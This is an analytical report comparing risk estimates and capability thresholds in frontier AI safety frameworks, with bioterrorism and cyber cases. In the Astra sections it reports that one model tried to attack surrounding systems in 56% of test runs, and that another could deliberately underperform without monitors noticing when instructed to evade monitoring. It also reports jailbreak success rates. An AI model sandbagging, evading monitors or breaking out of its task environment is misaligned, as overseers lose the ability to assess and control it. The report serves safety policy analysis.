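| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

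The reviewers disagreed strongly, which the medians do not show, and some of their ranges did not overlap. The six experts also expected AI to help fewer people than Righetti estimated. Their median for the number of people able to attack rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's estimate rose from 89,000 to 981,000.

The similar medians support Righetti's estimates less than they appear to, because the reviewers had seen those estimates and may have stayed close to them. The respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues had not seen them, so their answers are better evidence. The closest comparable figures in that survey rise from about 0.3% to about 2%, though they may include epidemics caused by laboratory accidents. The survey is not fully independent of Righetti's estimates, however, because he used other answers from it to set his parameters.

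GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives another set of figures, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year or $120 billion. These probabilities match the reviewers' medians rather than the author's estimates, and the summary does not explain the difference.

A later forecast fits the model well. In the Forecasting Research Institute study described earlier, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the novice trial found a fivefold uplift. Multiplying laboratory success by five for everyone without a doctorate, and changing nothing else, also doubles the risk in Righetti's model. The forecasters considered a wider range of outbreaks than the model does, so the match may be partly coincidence.

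Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) say that uncertain biological data and the role of unwritten, practical knowledge in laboratory work make it hard to measure uplift and set credible baselines. This is a problem for any model of this kind, and in Righetti's it makes L harder to estimate both with and without AI.

### Expected annual loss and the size of one event

Righetti concludes that the AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Based on US government guidance, he values each death at $8.75 million, which puts the cost of the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion.

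That figure does not meet the financial part of the definition, because it is below "hundreds of billions" and consists of a value placed on lives rather than economic damage. Righetti estimates economic damage separately at about $570,000 per death, or only $7 billion a year for 12,000 deaths.

The larger problem is that an expected annual loss is an average over many possible years, nearly all without such an epidemic. In the model with AI, a given year has about a 99% chance of no epidemic and a 1% chance of one that kills 2.5 million people on average. A typical year in the model therefore does not have 12,000 extra deaths. An average epidemic would cause about $1.4 trillion in economic damage, or $23 trillion including the value of the lives lost.

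Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people, so each qualifies as severe harm when the definition is applied to single events. But this is equally true at baseline, so this test can't measure AI's effect. Comparing expected deaths with the definition has the same weakness, because the baseline of 2,000 a year would already count as "thousands" without any help from AI.

According to the model, AI with these capabilities would raise the annual chance of a severe event from 0.15% to about 1.0%. If these rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one severe event in ten years would rise from about 1.5% to about 10%. OpenAI's definition sets no limit on probability, so it cannot be used to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

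The two quantities are useful for different decisions. A health service planning for an epidemic needs to know how many patients might arrive at once, while someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards can use the expected annual loss. On Righetti's figures, a safeguard that halved the added risk would be worth about $50 billion a year. He argues for targeted safeguards on this basis, and for weighing the expected deaths against other public health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics.

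## How capability thresholds work in frontier AI safety frameworks

Righetti's model uses an AI system's abilities to estimate an expected number of deaths. AI developers' frontier safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once an AI model reaches a capability threshold, whether or not anyone has made such an estimate. OpenAI calls its levels "High" and "Critical", Google DeepMind calls its own "critical capability levels", and Anthropic uses the term "capability thresholds".

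A developer first chooses a threat model, which is an account of how AI could lead to serious harm. It then defines the ability that would make this harm possible, tests its AI model for that ability, applies the safeguards tied to it, and decides whether to release the AI model.

The second and current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" the framework, but OpenAI appears not to have published a revision by the start of December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new procedures, including a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The April 2025 thresholds still appear to apply. Anthropic changes its policy more often. It rewrote the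 whole document as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July.

### Choosing which dangers to track

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be included. The harm must be new and hard to remedy, as described earlier, and it must also be severe. There must be a plausible route from the AI model to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the capability involved.

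A capability has to be measurable to have a threshold, since a threshold is useless without a test. A large risk can therefore go without a threshold because the tests for it are poor. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate group of "research categories", which it studies without setting levels. The list of risks covered also changes, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the April 2025 version no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

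### The assumptions inside a threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" can enable novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") to "create known biological or chemical threats". Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what the person could get from the tools available in 2021.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for weapons that already exist. It covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

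Both companies set another threshold for new weapons. The assumptions in the four definitions are as follows.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | Baseline for the help | Weapon | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Known threats | More likely and more frequent attacks by non-state actors |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | None stated | Novel threats; for a model working alone, also known ones under regulation | Possibly millions of deaths |
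| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | None stated | Existing kinds | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The best AI models of 2023 | New kinds | As bad as COVID-19 or worse |

These definitions include judgements about threat actors and impact. By writing "novice", OpenAI decided that help for people with little training would matter most at the High level. Anthropic decided how severe an outcome must be to meet its threshold when it compared the harm to COVID-19. Assessors using the three factors make the same kinds of judgement but revise them as evidence arrives. With a threshold, the company makes them once, when it writes the policy, and afterwards mainly tests the model.

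The definitions also don't cover how many people would use the help. In Righetti's AI scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic is 1.1% with his main estimates of willingness and 0.28% with the lower rate in his appendix. The AI model's abilities are the same in both cases, so it would be on the same side of either company's threshold.

The wording can also leave gaps between levels. On a natural reading, OpenAI's High level covers novices who make known weapons, and its Critical level covers experts who make new ones. An AI model that helped only experts, and only with known weapons, would reach neither level. This could matter because people with doctorates account for about 74% of the expected attacks in Righetti's baseline. If AI doubled their success in the laboratory and helped nobody else, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%. A model that useful to experts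 would probably also help some novices, but a test designed around novices might not show how much it helped the experts.

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity specifies the kind of target but not the attacker. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI says it is worried about a catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors", which could mean anyone from a state to a lone hobbyist. Because the targets must be hardened, a model that could attack only poorly defended small businesses would not qualify as Critical, even if it could attack thousands of them and the combined losses might be large.

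### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

A definition such as "meaningful assistance" does not specify which test results would meet it. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which tests will settle the question. OpenAI develops tests to indicate when a model may have reached a capability level. It also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore be more dangerous than its test results suggest.

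In its February 2026 announcement about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) described how hard it can be to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model reached a threshold for automating AI research, the company's policy at the time required a written case explaining the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

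A threshold requires a yes or no, so a small change in the evidence can make a large difference to what the developer must do. When the result is doubtful, it is sensible to write the report whichever answer the developer reaches, because this reduces the harm from a wrong "no". But it also weakens the purpose of the threshold, which was to determine in advance when the extra work is necessary.

### What the safeguards have to achieve

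For a model at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before release and security against theft during development. For a model at the Critical level, it must have safeguards during development even if it never plans a release. The April 2025 text does not set a standard for those Critical safeguards, and it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified one.

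OpenAI's test for release is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company considers how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place, but only after a model has reached a threshold and without attaching a number to that likelihood. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the April 2025 text, praises the text's clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. Without a required level, OpenAI could judge a filter sufficient whether it stops 95% or 99.9% of dangerous requests.

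Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For non-novel weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include software that blocks dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls. For the industry, it recommends a more demanding standard, under which developers would make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model as customers or steal it.

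The gap between Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the industry is larger for novel weapons. Anthropic expects that the industry would need security roughly at RAND's level SL4, which is meant to withstand attackers at about level OC4 on the scale described earlier. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those for non-novel weapons, applied to more uses, and policy proposals for detecting and responding to threats from novel weapons, but it does not promise SL4.

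Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore says it cannot commit on its own to the industry recommendations, but it has committed to staying in line with them if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. The argument is reasonable, but every developer can make it, and an outsider cannot easily check whether a company would really have been acting alone.

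### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. It disclosed this the same month in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

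OpenAI cited three kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. The company suspected that some of that material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finally, experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks that escaped the browser's protections and gained full control of the operating system.

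This is strong evidence of skill, and much closer to real attacks than the puzzles in older benchmarks. It does not quite match the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and to exploits "of all severity levels". The published examples concern browsers and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether the ability extends to other systems, such as the software that controls a power station. Where the evidence was uncertain, the company chose the higher, more cautious level.

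OpenAI's evidence for the designation contains no estimate of how many people would use Astra for an attack or how much damage they would do, because the definition did not require one. The company did consider attackers when it designed the safeguards, which address harm from malicious users and from the model taking unauthorised action without a malicious user. Including the second route to harm addresses the problem that the July break-in at Hugging Face posed for estimates of human adoption.

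### What followed from the Astra decision

OpenAI's response was more limited than a literal reading of "halt further development" would require. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. When it decided that Astra might be Critical, it required the strictest security for all work on the model and paused the tasks that did not yet meet this standard, while others continued. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

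OpenAI could argue that it followed the rule, because the halt applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and it had introduced its new requirements before it formally classified Astra as Critical. But its posts list many measures without stating a Critical standard that outsiders could compare them against. The threshold also probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. The two-week pause followed a real incident that didn't involve Astra, and OpenAI might have strengthened its controls even without a test result.

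OpenAI released the model to the public with restrictions. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it gave access first to a limited set of organisations and was to give it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It admitted that its checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security.

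OpenAI concluded that these safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. In its tests of attempts to talk the models into forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This calculation leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, which include classifiers that block misuse and reviews of suspicious activity. But the refusal rate alone cannot show that the remaining risk is small, and OpenAI did not publish an estimate of that risk alongside it.

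OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On September 9, however, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors detecting it.

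This last finding matters for the thresholds because a model that can hide its abilities can appear to be below a level it has reached. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should find a way to overcome such underperformance or else assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. The finding came from tests in which people had instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so it does not show that the model hid anything of its own accord.

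### What Anthropic's Risk Reports add

A threshold decision covers one ability of one model. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also required the company to publish Risk Reports, which explain how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and assess the overall risk. The reports must also say whether the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why.

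Anthropic describes them as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", which can reveal combined risks that judging each release alone could miss. If five models each added 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, none might look alarming, but together they could add 0.5 points. The total would be smaller if attackers could use any of the five equally well, since each additional model would then give them little extra help.

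The reports can also record changes in risk that a threshold does not capture. Suppose a model has long been above the threshold for non-novel weapons, and criminals then discover a reliable way around its safeguards. The model crosses no new threshold because its ability has not changed, but an honest report would have to give a higher estimate of risk. The estimate could also fall if governments improved their screening of DNA orders.

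Anthropic assesses its own models, so the value of its reports depends on outside checks. The company aims to have credible independent parties review the reports, which it publishes with redactions for security or commercial reasons. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

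A Risk Report comes closer to a three-factor assessment than a threshold decision does, but it does not provide a risk threshold. The policy's recommendations for the industry use phrases such as "reliably low" and "significantly more likely" where a risk threshold would use a number. Two reviewers could therefore accept the same estimate, such as a 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether Anthropic should have released the model.

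### Scoring the frameworks against other industries

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared 12 developers' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four groups, and gave relevant quotations and their reasons for each score. Anthropic had the highest total score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

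They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total a company would reach if it matched the highest score any company received on each criterion. If one company scored 50% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 10% and 50%, each would average 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 50%.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
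| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, the group that includes stating how much risk the company will tolerate. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, and none expressed it as a combination of severity and probability. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine it or notice when it loosens. Most developers also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which matters for policies that test only for listed dangers.

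These percentages do not measure safety, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and gave credit for the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that several of the researchers helped write, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that proposal. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The peer ceiling is harder to explain away, because at least one developer found each commitment in it practical enough to make. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3.0, and Risk Reports might change some of them.

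The wording of a framework also has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators can use these fines to enforce precise commitments, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

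In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, a narrower critique published in September 2025, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues used affordance analysis, which studies what a document makes possible for the people who use it. They classified each provision of the framework by whether it demands an action, leaving no way around it, or only requests, encourages or allows it. They also compared the dangers OpenAI tests for with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT.

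Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework requests tests in three of the 24 categories and requires none. More seriously, it leaves the final decision to OpenAI's chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members and can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and Coggins and colleagues noted that the chief executive was one of its leaders at the time.

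Some of Coggins and colleagues' analysis is too harsh. Many of the 24 categories, such as unfair discrimination, have little to do with sudden catastrophes, and OpenAI may deal with them elsewhere. They conclude that the framework "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" abilities because OpenAI dropped that level and requires no extra safeguards below High, but by their own scale "allows" would be more accurate. They also base part of their argument on the framework being only a PDF file, which would count equally against any written policy.

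Their point about authority is much stronger, and it applies directly to the Astra decision. OpenAI delayed work on a valuable model and restricted its release, so the framework evidently has some influence. But the same people who wanted to release Astra also judged that its safeguards were sufficient, and the April 2025 text would have let them reach that judgement with weaker safeguards. Good conduct in this case does not guarantee good conduct in others. When OpenAI described its procedures in November, it left similar room for discretion by saying that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review its decisions.

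Coggins and colleagues add that the framework gives the chief executive more freedom to release dangerous models if other developers have already done so. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic separates its own plans from its industry recommendations in response to the same competition.

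OpenAI has since proposed a series of thresholds that would apply to all developers. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be easier to compare between companies than "meaningful assistance" to a "novice", but it measures general ability. Two models with the same score could give very different amounts of help to someone trying to make a weapon, so developers would still need separate thresholds for misuse.

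## Risk estimates and capability thresholds compared

A developer that follows a capability threshold and one that follows a risk estimate would often treat the same AI model in the same way. They disagree when a capable model attracts few attackers or a weak one attracts many.

### Four cases

Suppose two developers test models that could help criminals attack companies. One adds safeguards if a model raises the chance that an attack succeeds by at least 10 percentage points. The other adds them if it expects the model to increase the damage from these attacks by more than $50 million a year. Suppose also that the criminals would make the same number of attempts with or without the model, so any added damage comes only from their higher success rate.

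| Rise in success rate | Attempts a year and damage per success | Added loss a year | Capability threshold | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10,000 at $1 million | $2 billion | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| 20 points | 100 at $100,000 | $2 million | Add safeguards | Release |
| 1 point | 10,000 at $1 million | $100 million | Release | Add safeguards |
| 1 point | 100 at $100,000 | $100,000 | Release | Release |

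When few attackers would misuse a capable model, the threshold may lead to needless safeguards. Monitoring uses computing power, and filters block some legitimate work. But releasing the model without safeguards would do much more harm if the developer has misjudged the attackers. If there is a 3% chance that they will be as numerous and destructive as in the top row, the expected loss rises from $2 million to about $62 million. This exceeds the $50 million limit, so a risk estimate that included this uncertainty would also lead to safeguards.

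If many attackers use a weak model, it could cause $100 million of extra damage a year without crossing the capability threshold, for example by helping criminals exploit known flaws a little more reliably. A risk estimate would include this damage, but only if the developer can measure such a small improvement. A trial would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 11%. If the developer acted on an estimated rise when the true rise was zero, it would be restricting a harmless model.

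Even when both approaches call for safeguards, a risk estimate can show how much loss the safeguards must prevent, which a capability threshold alone cannot. In the top row, safeguards that prevented 90% of the added loss would still leave $200 million a year, four times the limit. The developer would have to prevent 97.5% of the added loss to meet the limit.

Risk estimates and capability thresholds can both wrongly support releasing a model for the same reason. If testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, its low score would keep it below the threshold and make the risk estimate too low.

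### How the approaches work in practice

Developers can run automated tests before release, but much of the evidence about adoption comes afterwards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, suggests that before training a model, a company study how people have misused similar existing models. This only partly solves the problem, and it helps least when the new model is far more capable than its predecessors. Some evidence about capability is also slow to arrive, such as the results of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

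Risk estimates usually need more specialist time than capability thresholds do. SaferAI's workshop spent two hours on one stage of one type of attack, and Righetti drew on dozens of experts and forecasters for his bioterrorism model. Governments hold some of the necessary knowledge. CSIS recommends that a US government centre work with security agencies and national laboratories to develop tests comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Such tests would also be expensive. A threshold saves the most work when a cheap automated test shows that a model is far below it.

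Assessors can usually agree on a test score, but deciding whether it crosses a threshold takes judgement, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. Disagreement is more visible in risk estimates. In SaferAI's workshop, the highest estimate for the most capable model was almost twice the lowest. But when assessors give a number for each factor, they can see where they disagree and look for evidence on that point.

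Most safeguards don't reduce a model's underlying ability, so they cannot bring the model back below a threshold based on ability alone. Amazon avoided this problem by repeating its trial after adding safeguards. A risk estimate can also include the chance that attackers get past the safeguards or switch to another company's model.

Companies can manipulate both risk estimates and capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". If an estimate is the product of four factors, reducing each factor by 20% cuts the estimate by 59%. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack. Separate assessors have less opportunity to steer the total, but somebody must still check whether the stages depend on one another.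 With a capability threshold, a company can choose easy tests, make little effort to bring out the model's abilities, or rewrite the threshold.

Risk estimates are better than capability thresholds for comparing dangers, because assessors can express a cyber risk and a biological risk in the same unit. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can use these estimates to divide its safety budget without setting a limit on risk.

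### The best case for each

Capability thresholds are most useful for decisions that a developer cannot reverse, such as publishing an open-weight model. Waiting for evidence of adoption is also dangerous when attackers copy each other's methods quickly. Capability tests, which other researchers can repeat, give a developer some grounds for acting before adoption. Estimates of intent give much weaker grounds. Righetti's range for willingness is so wide that a company could use a figure within it to support almost any decision.

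The best argument for risk estimates is that every sensible threshold already depends on one. If a company writes down the assumptions behind its threshold, such as how many novices it assumes and what they might do, others can challenge them. An estimate also stops a company from mistaking a high test score for harm, and it shows whether safeguards are sufficient, as in the example where blocking 90% of the damage was not enough.

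Both arguments can hold because they apply to different decisions. Capability tests are better for deciding quickly whether to hold back a particular model, while risk estimates are more useful for deciding where to put the threshold and how strong the safeguards must be.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose combining the approaches. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It would then build risk models, which trace how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use them to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. The risk models would also help identify safeguards that could bring the risk back below the limit.

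Righetti's model can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic, and AI helps only science graduates. With his main estimates, each extra percentage point of laboratory success raises that chance by about 0.031 points:

20 million people × 26% operational success × 0.03 willing per million × 20% chance of escalation × 1% = 0.031%

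The risk therefore reaches the limit when graduates' laboratory success rises by 3.2 percentage points, from 1% to 4.2%. A trial with about 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. Such a trial is possible but demanding, since the actual novice trial had 153 participants in total.

The answer depends heavily on the estimate of willingness. With the lower rate in Righetti's appendix, one person in a billion, laboratory success would have to rise by 96 percentage points to reach the same limit. The combined approach does not remove this uncertainty, but it lets experts debate willingness while the company is writing its policy, rather than when a finished product is ready for release.

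Choosing the limit is also difficult. Many regulators copy limits from other industries, but these vary widely. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. If the limit in the example were one in a million, the capability threshold would be about three extra successes per 100,000 graduates, a difference too small for any practical trial to detect.

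Society could instead weigh AI's harms against its benefits. Shipping regulators have done this by using company revenue to measure benefit and aviation as the standard for how much benefit justifies a given risk. Revenue is a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis also has to account for the cost of safeguards and decide how cautious to be when the evidence is weak.

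Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Below the lower limit, it does not have to reduce the risk further. This approach could suit AI, because nobody knows enough to justify a single precise limit.

The size of a limit must also depend on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI developer applied the whole 0.1-percentage-point limit separately to each of ten types of attack, it could accept a total increase of almost one percentage point.

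Koessler and colleagues do not want an automatic rule while risk estimates are unreliable. Exceeding a risk threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold that is too high according to the estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them or the capability was very beneficial. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets a company ignore an inconvenient estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and say regulators may have to make their own estimates to check a company's.

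### What Berkeley researchers found in industry cyber thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, examines the cyber thresholds in developers' policies and proposes a way to make them more quantitative. It lists capability thresholds from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Meta instead started from harmful outcomes, such as an automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Other companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, acknowledged cyber risk but set no threshold for it.

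Many of the thresholds involved similar elements, such as finding unknown software flaws, inventing new attack strategies, targeting infrastructure and automating a whole attack. The Berkeley researchers identified five common weaknesses:

- Novelty: companies concentrate on unprecedented attacks and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary ones.
- Fixed cut-offs: a model is either above or below the line, with no probability of harm attached.
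- Vague wording: terms such as "meaningful" and "significant" have no clear definition.
- Unclear baselines: many companies compare a new model with existing AI, so rising risk can come to seem normal.
- Unclear scope: it is often uncertain whether the company is assessing the model alone or the model in the hands of a particular kind of attacker.

A few companies had used numerical measures. Magic, an AI developer, based its threshold partly on a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. Meta referred to flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, and the Berkeley researchers could not establish why.

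Two of their criticisms need qualifying. Their example of excessive attention to novelty is the complete takeover of a fully patched, well-defended network, which they considered unlikely at the time. Astra's success against hardened software later that year suggests that companies were right to prepare for such attacks. The broader criticism still holds, since Google found that most attackers were exploiting known flaws. The criticism of baselines applies less to OpenAI, whose current framework gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline.

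### Updating risk with a Bayesian network

The Berkeley researchers propose building these thresholds with Bayesian networks. Each uncertain fact in the diagram is a "node", and an arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. Building a network involves choosing the nodes, drawing the arrows, estimating the probabilities and checking the result. Here is a small invented example:

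- Capability: there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out most of a network attack.
- Adoption: criminals have a 60% chance of using it widely if it can, and a 10% chance if it cannot.
- Loss: there is a 20% chance that yearly criminal damage rises by more than $1 billion if they use it widely, and a 5% chance if they do not.

The chance of wide adoption is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. The chance of the loss is therefore 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5% = 8.75%, which would be below a risk threshold of 10%.

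Now suppose the model passes a test that is passed by 90% of models with the capability and 20% of models without it. The probability that it has the capability rises from 30% to 66%, the chance of wide adoption rises to 43%, and the chance of the loss rises to 11.4%, above the threshold. If investigators then found that criminals were not using the model widely, the chance of the loss would fall to 5%. A capability threshold would give the same result before and after the investigation.

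An analyst can also reason from an outcome back to its likely causes. If damage rose by more than $1 billion before anyone had tested the model, the probability of wide adoption would increase from 25% to 57%. The analyst can also change one node at a time to see which uncertainty matters most. The chance of the loss would be 14% if the model were known to have the capability, and 20% if criminals were known to use it widely. In this network, better evidence about adoption could change the decision more than another capability test.

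The Berkeley researchers propose combining test results, incident records and expert opinion. They suggest treating an expert's estimate as though it came from a certain number of observations, with a larger number for more confident experts. Suppose an expert estimates that 20% of attackers use a tool, and investigators then find it in 5 of 50 attacks. If the expert's opinion counts as 50 observations, the combined estimate is 15%. If it counts as five, the estimate is about 11%. Weighting by confidence can therefore make the combined estimate less accurate when a confident expert is wrong.

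Researchers could check a network by comparing it with known attack sequences, looking for missing factors and asking specialists to review it. They could also enter the data available before a past incident and see whether the network would have predicted the incident. This last check is the most demanding and would best show whether the estimates are useful.

The proposal has practical limits, which the Berkeley researchers largely acknowledge. Simple networks often treat an attack as either a success or a failure, with no partial success. Analysts have to keep updating the network's structure as well as its numbers. Security companies' reports are an important source of data but may exaggerate the threats that the companies' products address. The researchers prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations usually need historical data, but Righetti ran one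 with many inputs based on judgement. Neither method makes weak inputs reliable, and society still has to decide how much risk to accept.

### What the EU Code and American guidance ask for

Two official documents call for developers to consider more than capability. One is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models can follow the Code to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The other is the US AI Safety Institute's draft guide, NIST AI 800-1, which NIST, the standards body that published it, describes as voluntary best practice. The second draft of the guide, from January 2025, appears to be the latest version. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no further step after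 the public consultation closed on March 15 of that year.

| | EU Code of Practice | NIST AI 800-1 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors | Develop scenarios for each major risk and name the attackers that security must withstand | Describe each attacker, the steps they must complete, where the model helps and the resulting harm |
| Risk estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Estimate the likelihood and impact for each kind of threat |
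| Acceptable risk | Set measurable levels based on capability, explain why they keep risk acceptable and allow a safety margin | Apply the company's own risk tolerance and consider a safety margin |

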